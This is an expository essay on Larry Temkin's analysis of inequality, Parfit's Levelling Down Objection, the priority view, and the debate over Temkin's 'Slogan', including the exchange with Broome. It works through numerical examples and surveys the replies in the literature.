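# Larry Temkin's "Inequality", the Levelling Down Objection and the Slogan

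## Temkin's account of equality, from the 1983 thesis to the 1993 book

Larry Temkin, an American moral philosopher now emeritus at Rutgers University, wrote his doctoral thesis on inequality at Princeton in 1983 under the supervision of Derek Parfit. The thesis led to an article in 1986 and then to his book *Inequality* (1993). Temkin begins the book by asking when one situation is worse than another regarding inequality, a question that earlier writers had mostly passed over.

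Philosophers had usually asked whether equality is desirable and what people should have equal amounts of. In *Inequality*, an essay that condenses the book and shares its title, Temkin (2001) says it is premature to ask how much equality matters before understanding what it is. He set out to analyse egalitarianism more than to recommend it, although one late chapter of the book answers an objection at length.

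Temkin's examples give each person a number, or welfare level, that represents how well life goes for that person. Each unit is an equal benefit anywhere on the scale. He uses "welfare" broadly, to include much of what the economist Amartya Sen lists under freedom, agency and well-being.

### Equality as comparative fairness

On Temkin's view, inequality among equally deserving people makes an outcome bad in one respect. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, calls this telic egalitarianism, a name he takes from Parfit. Because the view is about outcomes, a telic egalitarian can think an inequality bad even if nobody caused it and nobody can do anything about it. Deontic egalitarians believe instead in a duty to promote equality, whether or not doing so makes the outcome better.

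The view is also non-instrumental. Many people favour equality only for the sake of something else, such as less suffering or more freedom, and Temkin thinks many of them wrongly consider themselves egalitarians in his sense. His test supposes that we can help the worse off either by taking from the better off or in a way that helps the worse off just as much but gives the better off even larger gains. Someone who cares only about suffering has no reason to prefer the first option, and so fails the test. John Rawls's maximin principle, on which we should make the worst-off group as well off as possible, also fails, since it permits a vast increase in inequality for a tiny gain to that group.

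Sen had argued that virtually every moral theory requires equality of something. Temkin partly agrees, since utilitarians count everyone's interests equally and libertarians give everyone the same rights, so both treat people impartially. But neither has a basic concern with how people fare relative to one another. Temkin calls this concern equality as comparability and argues that it distinguishes egalitarians from the others.

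Temkin's central claim is that an outcome is unfair, and to that extent bad, when some people in it fare worse than others "through no fault or choice of their own". He remarks that if one child gets a piece of candy and another gets two, the first will at once call it unfair. He thinks this reaction captures the core of our concern for equality, which is the part of our concern for fairness that deals with how people fare compared with others. It follows that deserved inequalities, if there are any, are not bad at all. Nothing is wrong, as far as equality goes, when parents freely sacrifice so that their children will live better than they did, or when a criminal who could have prospered honestly ends up worse off than his neighbours. It is hard to say how often people really are worse off through no fault or choice of their own, and Temkin concedes that a complete answer might require solving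 the problem of free will.

The appeal to fairness also gives him a reply to the charge that egalitarians are merely envious. Someone today can condemn the gap between an ancient clan leader and his followers while knowing she is far better off than the leader was.

Temkin argues that any sensible egalitarian is a pluralist, who holds equality as one ideal among several. A world where everyone is at level 100 and a world where everyone is at level 50 are both perfectly equal, yet the first is plainly better. He therefore distinguishes how outcomes compare in one respect, such as equality, from how they compare all things considered, when every ideal is given its due weight. Much of his later defence rests on this distinction.

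Temkin is also a pluralist about equality itself. Suppose two societies have the same small rich group and the same large poor one, but membership is hereditary in the first, while every newborn in the second has an equal chance of ending up rich. The two societies are equally unequal in welfare, but Temkin thinks the second is better, largely because opportunity is equal there. He still finds it objectionable that so many people in it fare badly through no choice of their own.

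### Complaints and the three situations

To compare unequal outcomes, Temkin introduces the complaint, a measure of how unfairly one person fares compared with others. A person's complaint does not depend on their feelings. In the 1986 article, quoted at length in Cowell and Ebert's *Complaints and inequality* (2004), he explains that the worst off have a complaint even if they never voice one, and that the best off have none even if inequality troubles them deeply.

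We then have to choose a reference point and a way to combine different people's complaints. A person's complaint might depend on the gap between her and the best-off person, all those better off than she is, or the average. To combine complaints, we could look chiefly at the largest, add them all up, or add them up with extra weight for the larger ones.

A small example shows that these choices matter a great deal. The figures are not Temkin's, but the cases follow a sequence he uses throughout. In the example, 100 equally deserving people are each at level 100 or level 50. One person is at 50 in the first situation, 50 people are in the second, and 99 are in the third.

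| Measure | 1 person at 50 | 50 people at 50 | 99 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest complaint, against the average | 49.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Sum of complaints, against the average | 49.5 | 1,250 | 49.5 |
| Sum of complaints, against the best off | 50 | 2,500 | 4,950 |

Inequality gets steadily better by the first measure, worse and then better by the second, and steadily worse by the third. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and all three measures concern equality.

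Temkin argues that each ordering has intuitive support. The first fits the case of a tyrant who picks out a handful of people to humiliate, where the unfairness seems especially sharp because so few bear all of it. The second appeals to anyone who thinks of equality as uniformity, since a world with a single exception looks nearly uniform whether the exception is rich or poor. The third draws support from the answers audiences give when he asks them to name the worst periods of inequality in history. They often name medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury above a mass of peasants, though he admits that other moral concerns may influence such answers. The choice of ordering has practical consequences, and he came to worry that helping only some of the world's poor might worsen inequality.

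The last measure behaves oddly at the end of the sequence if the one remaining person at 100 also drops to 50, because the total then falls from 4,950 to zero. Cowell and Ebert note this jump for their own family of measures. The Levelling Down Objection relies on changes like this one, which harms one person and helps nobody.

### The twelve aspects

Three reference points and three ways of combining complaints yield nine measures. Temkin calls each an "aspect" of inequality, and he counts at least twelve aspects in all. McKerlie (1995), in *Larry S. Temkin Inequality*, a critical notice of the book, lists the other three as Gratuitousness, Deviation and Social Inequality, which Temkin does not formulate in terms of individual complaints.

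Gratuitousness concerns how pointless an inequality seems. In the first situation, 99 people could each give up half a unit to raise the remaining person by 49.5. In the third, one person would have to lose 49.5 units to give everyone else half a unit. The first inequality looks much harder to excuse, so the sequence improves by this aspect. Deviation is the total distance from the closest situation in which everyone is equal, which Temkin places at the median level. In the example the distances are 50, 2,500 and 50, so the pattern is again "worse, then better".

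Giving extra weight to larger complaints can break ties that simple addition leaves. If we measure complaints against the average and just add them, the first and third situations both score 49.5. If we square each complaint before adding (one way among many of giving weight to size), the first scores about 2,450 and the third about 25. The first situation, with one person far below everybody else, now counts as much worse than the third, with 99 people slightly below the average.

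Temkin finds some of the aspects more appealing than others, but he claims that each captures something in egalitarian thinking that is hard to dismiss. Because the aspects often conflict, and some seem to rest on contrary views, he allows that a reader might decide the notion of equality is largely inconsistent. The reader could instead accept that the notion is many-sided and partly incomplete, so that some pairs of outcomes may have no definite ranking regarding inequality.

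McKerlie doubted that the evidence forces this choice. He observed that the aspects which depart from the "worse, then better" ordering all rely either on the largest complaint or on comparison with the best off. He suggested that perhaps we think about equality in a single way, and hesitate over certain diagrams because an increase in inequality is harder to see in some than in others. A natural candidate is the sum of all the gaps between individuals, which in the example is 4,950, then 125,000, then 4,950. The suggestion has some force, because we cannot tell from hesitation alone whether several principles conflict or one principle is hard to apply. It does less to explain the medieval Europe answer, which people give without seeing a diagram.

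There is a little experimental evidence that complaints reflect how people think about inequality. Devooght (2003), in *Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'*, tested the approach with student questionnaires, and a considerable majority gave answers that fit one combination, the weighted sum of complaints relative to the average. This result cannot show that the less popular aspects are mistaken, and a principle's popularity with students is weak evidence of its truth.

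Economists took up the idea too. Cowell and Ebert started from standard axioms about income distributions and derived a family of indices built on gaps from the richest person. With incomes in ascending order from x₁ to xₙ, the index is

T = [Σ wₖ(xₙ − xₖ)^e]^(1/e),

where the sum runs over everyone except the richest, the weights wₖ are positive and add up to one, and e sets how sensitive the index is to large gaps. At e = 1 it is a weighted sum of complaints. As e grows without limit it approaches the largest complaint alone. Economists usually require that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one should reduce inequality. An evenly weighted sum fails this among the people below the top, because one person's complaint shrinks by exactly as much as the other's grows. Cowell and Ebert show that the requirement holds if e is above 1 and the weights never increase with income, or if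 e equals 1 and the weights strictly fall. Temkin's informal idea thus has a precise form, though the axioms leave the ethical choice of weights open.

### Complex, individualistic and comparative

Temkin sums up inequality as complex (because of its twelve aspects), individualistic and essentially comparative. He says most people had taken it to be simple, holistic and essentially distributive.

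Temkin uses "individualistic" to mean that complaints belong to persons. People often ask whether the inequality he works on is between races, sexes or countries, and he replies that groups are not the proper objects of moral concern. If white people are on average better off than Black people, an egalitarian will favour transfers from well-off white people to badly-off Black people, but should oppose transfers from badly-off white people to well-off Black people, except perhaps for indirect, long-term reasons. "Comparative" distinguishes his view from those on which it matters how a quantity of good is spread, but does not fundamentally matter how one person fares relative to another.

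Temkin then asks whether a given gap is worse among the poor than among the rich. Someone at level 1,000 has half as much as a person at 2,000, while someone at 1,000,000 has 99.9 per cent as much as a person at 1,001,000. The gap is 1,000 both times, but Temkin thinks the first person fares far worse relative to the other, so inequality matters more at low levels. He also thinks many economists' measures give this too much weight. If only proportions count, being 9 units behind at level 1 is exactly as bad as being 900 units behind at level 100, and he finds that too strong.

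McKerlie objected that Temkin never explains why ratios should matter more than absolute gaps. If one basketball player makes two three-point shots in a season and another makes one, we would naturally say that the first made one more, not twice as many. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Ratios of welfare also need a fixed zero, which a scale can lack even if its equal units represent equal benefits. Rabinowicz (2003), in *The size of inequality and its badness*, offers a way to keep part of Temkin's view by separating how large an inequality is from how bad it is. One could then measure the size of a gap by subtraction and still hold that the same gap is worse at lower levels of welfare.

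Economists commonly assume that doubling the number of people at every level leaves inequality unchanged. Temkin disagrees. He argues that if it is bad for someone to be worse off than others through no fault of her own, it should be worse for two people to be in that position. He also argues that ideals such as utility and equality may have to share certain formal features for our all-things-considered judgments to be consistent.

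McKerlie pressed harder here, comparing the theory to negative utilitarianism, which counts pain and ignores pleasure, because complaints only ever count against an outcome. If a thousand people at level 100 are added to the situation with one person at 50, almost everyone is perfectly equal to almost everyone else, yet the lone person's complaint against the average rises slightly and nothing in the theory can offset it. If 99 more people at level 50 are added instead, the largest complaint against the average drops from 49.5 to about 24.9, so by that aspect the inequality is less bad. McKerlie proposes giving equality between people a positive value of its own, or admitting a part of equality that does not reduce to individuals. Temkin can answer the second case by pointing to his other aspects, most of which imply that the inequality is worse. The first is harder for him, since it challenges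 his decision to base the theory on complaints at all.

Temkin also asks whether egalitarians should compare whole lives or parts of them. Drawing on an earlier article by McKerlie, he imagines two equally deserving servants of God. One is blessed for forty years while the other lives in misery, and then they change places for forty more. Their lives as wholes are equally good, but Temkin thinks an egalitarian can still object, just as she can object to a caste system that rotates its members through every caste. He thinks egalitarians can properly compare whole lives, people's situations at the same time, and the same stages of different lives. Whether the old have a claim on the young may depend on which comparison we use, since many elderly people are worse off than today's youth right now, but it is much less clear that their lives as a whole have gone worse.

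### The reception of the book

Reviewers treated the book as important and demanding. Narveson (1996), in *Inequality*, warned that many would find its chapters of diagrams and acronyms "rather hard on the brain", but granted that the diagrams were clear and the terminology to the point. Rakowski (1996), in *Inequality, Larry S. Temkin*, thought philosophers and economists could benefit from it even if they rejected some of its main claims. McKerlie, despite his objections, wrote that people interested in moral egalitarianism would have to take up Temkin's questions and "think about them in Temkin's way".

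The most pointed response came from the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp in the *Times Literary Supplement* of 24 June 1994. Temkin had distinguished egalitarianism from what he then called extended humanitarianism, now known as prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are in absolute terms. He drew this distinction as early as chapter six of the 1983 thesis to show that many self-described egalitarians actually hold the second view. Crisp praised the book warmly but turned the distinction against Temkin, writing that its clarity "marks the end of egalitarianism as a coherent practical political doctrine", words the publisher of *Inequality* later used as an endorsement. Temkin replied that Crisp had accepted his claims "with a bit too much enthusiasm".

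## Parfit's Levelling Down Objection and Temkin's diagnosis, 1991 to 2000

Many people gave up egalitarianism for prioritarianism because of an argument that Parfit (1995) named the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas in November 1991. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way an improvement, however it comes about. Suppose a natural disaster strikes only the better off and leaves them exactly as badly off as everyone else. Nobody gains, yet telic egalitarians have to say that something about what happened is good. Parfit reported that many people find this absurd. He credited Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and Temkin's book with suggesting the argument.

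### Blinding the sighted

The best-known version concerns a world where half the people are blind. Parfit first considered a milder proposal, to take one eye from each sighted person and give it to a blind person. He imagined that every birth produces twins, one of them blind, and that surgeons always transplant an eye from the sighted twin to the other. He was inclined to think this policy justified. Even someone who disagrees should admit that it is good in one way, since it lets the blind see.

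One example used in the Levelling Down Objection is destroying the eyes of sighted people without giving them to anyone else. Telic egalitarians who regret natural inequalities must say that the result would be in one way better, because blindness would no longer make anyone worse off than others. They could avoid this conclusion by caring only about inequality in resources. But they would still have to say that a disaster would be in one way welcome if it destroyed the extra wealth of the rich and helped no one, which Parfit found almost as implausible.

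In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* (2000), Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but that we should not blind everyone, because "equality is not all that matters". This answers the charge that egalitarians must recommend levelling down, but does not by itself answer Parfit's objection that the all-blind world is in no respect better. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) separates these two charges and describes pluralism as the standard answer to the first, which concerns what we ought to do all things considered.

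Some numbers make the difference plain. Two people are at 100 and 200, and the better-off person drops to 100. Total welfare falls from 300 to 200, and the gap between them falls from 100 to 0. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the value of an outcome is

V = total welfare − k × gap,

where k is the weight we give to equality. Value is 300 − 100k before the change and 200 after it, so the change is an overall gain only if k is greater than 1. But the part of the formula that concerns equality improves by 100k, which is a gain in one respect for any positive k. Someone who sets k at 0.1 thinks the change a disaster, taking value from 290 to 200, and is still open to the objection.

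Parfit called egalitarians Moderates if they think that levelling down is never better overall, and he defended them against the charge that their view is trivial. A Moderate can think that having everyone at 100 is worse than having half the population at 100 and half at 200, but better than having half at 70 and half at 200, even though the better off would then gain more than three times what the worse off would lose. In the two-person formula, both judgments follow if k is between about 0.54 and 1.

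Being a Moderate is harder in a large population. Take the earlier example with 99 people at 50 and one at 100, where complaints against the best-off person add up to 4,950. If that person falls to 50, total welfare drops by only 50. If k is the weight given to the sum of complaints, a Moderate must keep k at or below 1/99. With a million people at 50, the limit is one-millionth. Complaints against the average add up to only 49.5 in the 100-person example, so k could be as high as 1. Parfit thought it more plausible to compare people with the average than with the best off, so cases like this, which Shelly Kagan had raised with him, did not trouble him much. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, raises this difficulty for pluralists. He argues that, on one way of measuring the badness of inequality, the objection leaves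 that badness with only minimal weight in our overall judgments.

### The Divided World and the Priority View

Someone who accepts the objection may still prefer some equal outcomes to unequal ones with more welfare. Parfit imagined a Divided World, in which two groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, each unaware that the other exists. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Average welfare is higher in the unequal world, at 150, but we may think the equal world better.

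The usual complaints about inequality do not explain this preference. The worse-off group cannot envy people it has never heard of, nor can those people dominate it. Deontic egalitarians have nothing to object to either, since no one has done anything wrong. A telic egalitarian can explain the preference by saying that the inequality is bad in itself. Parfit offered another explanation, which he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

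To prefer the equal world on this view, we have to think that the 40 units gained by each person in the worse-off half matter more than the 60 units lost by each person in the other half. A unit between 100 and 140 must therefore count, on average, more than one and a half times as much as a unit between 140 and 200. Parfit did not say how steeply the importance of benefits should decline, and thought we have to use our judgment.

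Because the priority view is easily mistaken for a view about equality, Parfit compared it to the effects of altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, benefits to the badly off matter more because of how badly off they are, and would matter just as much if nobody were better off. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in levelling down. The benefits that the better-off person loses matter less than the same benefits would to someone worse off, but they still matter, and no one else gains.

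Temkin had called this view "extended humanitarianism" in his thesis because humanitarians want to improve the lot of the worse off, mainly by relieving suffering. He traces Parfit's term to an unpublished manuscript of 1989. Parfit found similar ideas in several writers, including Raz, who had argued that we are moved by the hunger of the hungry and the suffering of the ill, and that comparing them with their neighbours only shows us whose need is greater.

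Temkin thinks the Priority View is plausible in its own right, but not as an account of equality. If two groups at 10 and 20 rise to 1,000 and 2,000, a prioritarian has reason only to be pleased, though the gap between them has grown from 10 to 1,000. The view also cannot make sense of well-off people who feel uneasy about faring better than others. A prioritarian in their position can regret that others fare badly, but her only possible regret about her own welfare is that it is not higher.

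### The Slogan

Temkin argues that people find the Levelling Down Objection so convincing because of a principle he calls the Slogan. They usually put the objection as a question: how could equality make the all-blind world better in any respect, if it is better for nobody? Loosely stated, the Slogan is that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one, or better if it is better for no one.

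Applied to the fall from (100, 200) to (100, 100), the loose form of the Slogan implies only that the change is not an improvement overall. This excludes values of k above 1, which Moderates reject anyway. The objection has to exclude every positive k, and that requires the stronger claim that one situation cannot be better or worse than another *in any respect* unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. Temkin thinks people rely on this strong form when they say there is no reason at all to level down.

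Temkin thinks people seldom state the Slogan openly, although it lies behind many arguments that have nothing to do with blindness. One is the economists' case for Pareto optimality. A situation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Many people think it irrational, and even wrong, to pass up a chance to help some people without making others worse off, and Temkin believes that this conviction owes much to the Slogan. Perhaps it does, but the conviction does not require the Slogan's strong form. People can favour such changes simply because they think them improvements overall, as Moderates do.

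The other argument is Parfit's Mere Addition case. In a world A, everyone has a very good life. A+ contains the same people, just as well off, plus an extra group whose lives are less good but well worth living, and who affect no one else. Temkin remembers auditing a graduate seminar at Princeton where several students said that A+ was worse because of its inequality. Parfit asked how that could be, since the original people were no worse off, and the extra people had lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed. Temkin and most of the others found this reply crushing, he now believes, because they tacitly accepted the Slogan. Parfit denied appealing to it, and Temkin concedes that textual evidence supports Parfit, so Temkin's claim is about what convinced the audience.

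Parfit had already discussed Temkin's diagnosis near the end of the Kansas lecture, where he called much the same principle the Person-affecting Claim. He first asked whether inequality is in itself bad for the people who are worse off. If it were, levelling down would benefit them in one way, and the objection would lose its basis. He thought it was not, because someone who is worse off would gain from being raised to other people's level but would gain nothing if people they had never heard of sank to theirs. Telic egalitarians therefore have to say that inequality can be bad even when it is bad for no one.

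Parfit did not think this was enough to refute them. He asked whether it would have been better if Hitler, unknown to anyone else, had suffered for what he did. Parfit rejected retribution, but only because he thought it required an impossible kind of free will. Rejecting it because Hitler's suffering would not have been good for Hitler would have seemed inadequate to him. If being good for no one is not enough reason to reject retribution, it is unclear why it should be enough to reject equality. He concluded that the Person-affecting Claim has less force than the Levelling Down Objection and cannot be used to strengthen it. He thought the objection itself had "great force" but was not decisive.

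Twenty years later, in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) was more explicit. He wrote that the objection assumes only that nothing would be better if everyone suffered misfortunes that made them all equally badly off, not that an outcome must benefit someone to be in any way better. We might grant that keeping a promise can improve an outcome without benefiting anybody, and still be unable to believe that levelling down does. He suggested that on reflection we may find that we never really cared about equality, but wanted resources to go to the worse off for their own sake. He also argued that Moderates cannot defend their view by pointing to its sensible overall verdicts, since a moral theory should be right about which facts make outcomes better. But he still thought that the objection was not decisive and that disagreeing with it was not absurd.

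Parfit's restatement limits what Temkin can achieve by attacking the Slogan. Temkin is probably right that many people's objection relies on the Slogan, because asking "better for whom?" assumes a general principle. But some people find it incredible that universal blindness is in any way an improvement, and a counterexample to the Slogan that concerns something else need not change their minds. Temkin answers that a heartfelt denial is not an argument. That seems fair, although his own claim that undeserved inequality is bad because it is unfair also rests on a judgment that his opponents may not share.

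### Whether prioritarians escape

The objection would do little for prioritarianism if prioritarians faced the same difficulty. The philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that they do, and Temkin restates his argument. In the earlier example of two people at 100 and 200, if we can give ten units to either of them, the benefit is the same size whoever gets it. If an outcome improves only to the extent that people benefit, the result should be equally good whichever person we help. Prioritarians think it better to help the person at 100, so they believe in some extra value that is not a benefit to anyone. On this argument, they too have abandoned the person-affecting outlook that made levelling down seem pointless.

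Temkin is "not completely sure what to make of" the argument, and his caution seems right. The argument does not apply to prioritarians whose view is only about what we ought to do. Those who rank outcomes can reply that, when the same people exist in each, they never rank one outcome above another unless it is better for somebody, which is all the Slogan requires. They reject the further idea that equal benefits always improve an outcome equally, which looks more like utilitarianism than like a suspicion of levelling down. Temkin thinks that anyone drawn to the Slogan should also be drawn to this idea, but a prioritarian can fairly ask for a reason.

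Persson later argued that levelling down could be an even worse problem for prioritarians than for egalitarians. Part of the dispute is about the average moral value of units of benefit. When the person at 200 loses 100 units, this average rises because the lost units mattered least. Prioritarians do not care about this average. Porter (2011), in *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection*, replied that Persson's argument works only if indifference to the average implies indifference to the overall value of benefits. Persson defended his argument in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion* (2011), while repeating that he does not find the Levelling Down Objection serious for either view.

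Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, points out that everyone in the debate uses the phrase "better in one respect" but that nobody had analysed it. On the analysis he proposes, prioritarians are no less vulnerable to the objection than egalitarians, so the objection's proponents must either find a better analysis or drop the objection.

An example, not taken from Brown, illustrates the problem. Suppose a prioritarian scores each life by the square root of its welfare and adds up the scores. The pair (100, 200) then scores about 24.14, the same as two people at about 145.7 each. We could also describe her as valuing total welfare, here 300, minus a penalty of about 8.6 for its unequal distribution. Levelling down to (100, 100) reduces the total to 200 and the penalty to zero. Both descriptions rank outcomes the same way, but under the second, levelling down is an improvement in one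 respect.

She can object that the penalty is not among her reasons. A mathematician could also describe breathlessness in terms of the gaps between climbers, even though it depends only on altitude. This is a good answer, but it means that we cannot infer the respects in which an outcome is better just from how someone ranks outcomes. We also need to know why she values them, so the Levelling Down Objection depends on an account of such reasons that its proponents had not given.

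### Keeping equality and softening the implication

Temkin accepts that levelling down is in one respect better, but in a note to his chapter he sets out ways for other egalitarians to avoid saying so, or to make it easier to accept. They could separate what is good from what we have reason to do. On this approach, blinding innocent people is so wrong that we have no reason at all to do it, even though some good would result. This may explain much of our horror at the example, but it doesn't help with Parfit's natural disaster, where nobody does anything wrong.

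Alternatively, the value of equality could depend on its context. Temkin draws on work by Kagan and by Frances Kamm, who argued that the same feature can add value in one setting and none in another. Equality might be good in itself in most circumstances but have no value in a world where everyone is blind, because the blindness would cancel its value rather than outweigh it. Andrew Williams suggested calling this view conditional non-instrumental egalitarianism. In the formula, k would then vary and sometimes fall to zero.

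It is hard to say when equality counts. Suppose it counts only if the change also helps someone who was worse off. A move from (100, 200) to (100, 100) then earns no credit for equality, while a move to (101, 101) earns full credit for closing a gap of 100. It is strange for one unit to make so much difference. A defender could let the credit grow with the benefit to the worse off, but then the benefit seems to be what matters. Temkin does not pursue the idea, because he thinks egalitarians can reject the objection outright.

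In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that inequality is bad because it stigmatises people, weakens their self-respect, puts some in the power of others, makes people servile and spoils fellowship. He calls his view broadly telic because he thinks relations between equals are valuable for more than their effects on welfare. But he denies that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others.

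O'Neill imagines a class-ridden society, with half the people at a welfare level of 100 and half at 150, that becomes a society of equals with everyone at 99. Everyone is worse off overall, but some have gained in self-respect or escaped humiliation. Even under the strong form of the Slogan, we can call this change better in one respect, since it is better for someone in one respect. O'Neill thinks the change can be partly good even if nobody gains in any way, because living as equals may have a value that is not a benefit to anyone. He accepts the objection only for a case in which everyone falls to 75 and the two groups take turns oppressing each other, so they have equal welfare but do not live as equals.

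This gives egalitarians a definite answer when critics ask what could be good about levelling down. It also narrows their view considerably. The two halves of the Divided World have no relations, so O'Neill finds no egalitarian reason to prefer the equal outcome there. He can still prefer it, because he thinks egalitarians should also accept that benefits to people who are worse off matter more. But he has to give up Temkin's view that inequality is unfair even between groups that will never meet.

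## Temkin's case against the Slogan and the replies to it, 1993 to the present

Temkin wanted to refute the Slogan without assuming that equality matters, since the Slogan's defenders could otherwise accuse him of rejecting it only to save his own view. He looked for cases about things other than equality, in which one outcome seems worse than another in some respect although it is worse for nobody. He presented his arguments in the ninth chapter of *Inequality* and in the essay "Harmful Goods, Harmless Bads", both published in 1993. His 2000 essay combined them and added a reply to the philosopher John Broome.

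### The Non-Identity Problem

Parfit set out the Non-Identity Problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It arises because our choices affect when people conceive children, and therefore which people ever exist. In Temkin's version, one generation has to choose between two policies. Under "live for today" they have children immediately and use up natural resources. Under "take care of tomorrow" they wait a few years and conserve resources, so they fare slightly less well than they do now, but their children fare as well as they do. If people are now at level 100, the results might look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

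| Policy | Parents | Children conceived early | Children conceived later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live for today | 110 | 60 | never exist |
| Take care of tomorrow | 95 | never exist | 95 |

Most people think "live for today" is worse, but it seems to be worse for no one. The parents are 15 units better off. The early children would never have existed under the other policy, so if a life at 60 is worth living, they have lost nothing. The later children never exist, and Temkin agrees with Parfit that we do not harm people by failing to conceive them. The Slogan therefore implies that "live for today" is not worse in any respect.

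The argument works only if the policy is not worse for the parents in any respect. Real parents would probably suffer somehow, perhaps from watching their children struggle, but we can imagine parents who don't. Parfit describes a simpler case in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease and live only to forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most of us think it would be worse if she did not wait, though this would not be worse for the child she has, whose life would probably be well worth living.

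One response is to deny that anything is wrong in some of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* considers parents who have a child together when each could have had a healthier or cleverer child with someone else. It seems plausible that they did nothing wrong. But that judgment is about the parents' conduct, whereas the Slogan is about outcomes. We can accept the judgment and still think that the existence of a healthier child would have been in one way better.

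Restricting the Slogan to cases where the same people exist in both outcomes is more promising. There is a good reason for this restriction, since calling one outcome worse for someone normally means comparing how well that person fares in each. The restricted Slogan still supports the Levelling Down Objection, because taking from the better off doesn't change who exists. Temkin himself concludes only that we must reject the Slogan or limit its scope. Xu (2024), in *水準低下批判に対する反論* ("A Reply to the Levelling Down Objection"), sides with Temkin overall but concedes that such restrictions can save the Slogan from his counterexamples.

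Anyone who accepts the restriction can no longer use the Slogan in Parfit's Mere Addition case, where one outcome contains extra people. However, the Non-Identity Problem does not support ideals beyond welfare. If there are as many children as parents, average welfare is 85 under "live for today" and 95 under "take care of tomorrow", so someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare gets the intuitive answer without any such ideal. Nils Holtug later revised the Slogan along these lines so that it could compare outcomes containing different people.

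### Saints and sinners

Temkin's main counterexample compares two afterlives for the same saints and sinners. Suppose that in the first, the saints have a welfare level of 100 and the sinners 20, which is what they deserve. In the second, the saints are still at 100 but the sinners are at 150. Proportional justice is the ideal that people should fare in proportion to how well they have acted, and the second afterlife is worse by this standard. But it is worse for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it is not worse in any respect. Temkin thinks most people would find this hard to accept if the sinners were mass murderers. He asks what reason even God could have for preferring the first afterlife if the Slogan were true.

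The example assumes that it matters in itself whether people get what they deserve. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, treats this as widely accepted, along with the claim that some people deserve more than others. Readers can accept the example without favouring harsh punishment. Temkin sympathises with those who think that nobody deserves to suffer greatly, or perhaps at all. They need only believe that people should not benefit from crime, and in particular that evil people should not lead blissful lives or be better off than saints. The sinners' life at level 20 could be fairly pleasant.

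Defenders of the Slogan could restrict it again so that it does not apply where desert is at stake. This exception is harder to justify than the one for outcomes that contain different people, because the same saints and sinners exist in both outcomes and we can easily say how each person fares. Once defenders make an exception for one ideal, they also need an argument against making one for equality. They cannot appeal to the Slogan for that argument, because its scope is what is in dispute.

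### The exchange with Broome

Broome discussed the example in *Weighing Goods* (1991), before Temkin's book came out. He was defending the principle of personal good, on which two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Broome agreed that the sinners' rise may be bad, but thought that if so, it is bad for the saints, because "to suffer an injustice is bad for you". On his view, the saints only appear to stay at 100. If the injustice makes them 10 units worse off, they are really at 90.

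Any such harm makes the second afterlife worse in one respect. Broome also thought the harm might make it worse on balance, which is harder to believe. For that to happen, if the two groups are the same size and we weigh gains and losses equally, the injustice would have to harm each saint by more than the 130 units that each sinner gains. That would put the saints below −30, though nothing else in their lives has changed.

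Temkin replies that the saints may know nothing about the sinners, who live in a separate and even better heaven, or may know and be happy for them, since they are saints. He doubts that the saints' lives are any worse in either case, but the injustice seems just as great. Broome could answer that ignorance does not always protect us from harm, as when friends betray us behind our backs. But those friends are doing something to us, while the sinners have no dealings with the saints.

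Temkin then grants, for the sake of argument, that injustice harms the saints, but supposes that their circumstances improve enough to make up for it. After we subtract the harm, they are at 101 and the sinners at 150. The principle of personal good implies that the second afterlife is better. Temkin thinks it is still worse, because the sinners still fare better than the saints, although he admits that Broome could accuse him of counting the injustice twice. This version does not threaten the Slogan, because the second afterlife is worse for the saints in one respect.

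Parfit devised a further variation with no saints. The sinners either get the 20 they deserve or enjoy 150, which is more than they would have deserved as saints. If the injustice has to be bad for someone, it must be bad for the sinners. Hegel might have accepted this, since he thought punishment honours criminals as rational beings and that they have a right to it. Temkin thinks clear-thinking criminals would happily give up that right.

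Broome agreed that the sinners are not worse off at 150, but denied there is any injustice. He thought desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another. Sinners should be worse off than saints, but no particular level is right for either group. Similarly, a world where natural conditions make life hard for a population of saints may not be very good, but it is not unjust.

Temkin accepts that desert is partly relative, so that if everyone is going to get more than they deserve, it is more just for the saints to stay proportionally ahead. But he argues that it is also partly absolute. On Broome's view, as long as decent citizens stay proportionally ahead of vicious thugs, we have no reason of justice to care whether everyone's life is splendid, everyone's life is wretched, or the citizens do well and the thugs badly. Temkin thinks the last is clearly the most just. He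 also cites Kant, H. J. McCloskey and W. D. Ross, who held that punishment should fit the crime and not merely be heavier for worse crimes.

Temkin's appeal to punishment is weaker than he suggests. He lists three convictions: that the guilty should suffer punishment, that the innocent should not, and that punishment should not be excessive. The last two concern people who suffer more than they deserve, which is bad for them on any view. Only the first counts against Broome's principle. Still, many people hold it, and a purely relative view of desert does not answer the case of the saints who are unaware of the sinners. Broome wrote that he found his principle more appealing than the counterexamples to it, and Temkin replied, "My intuitions go the other way."

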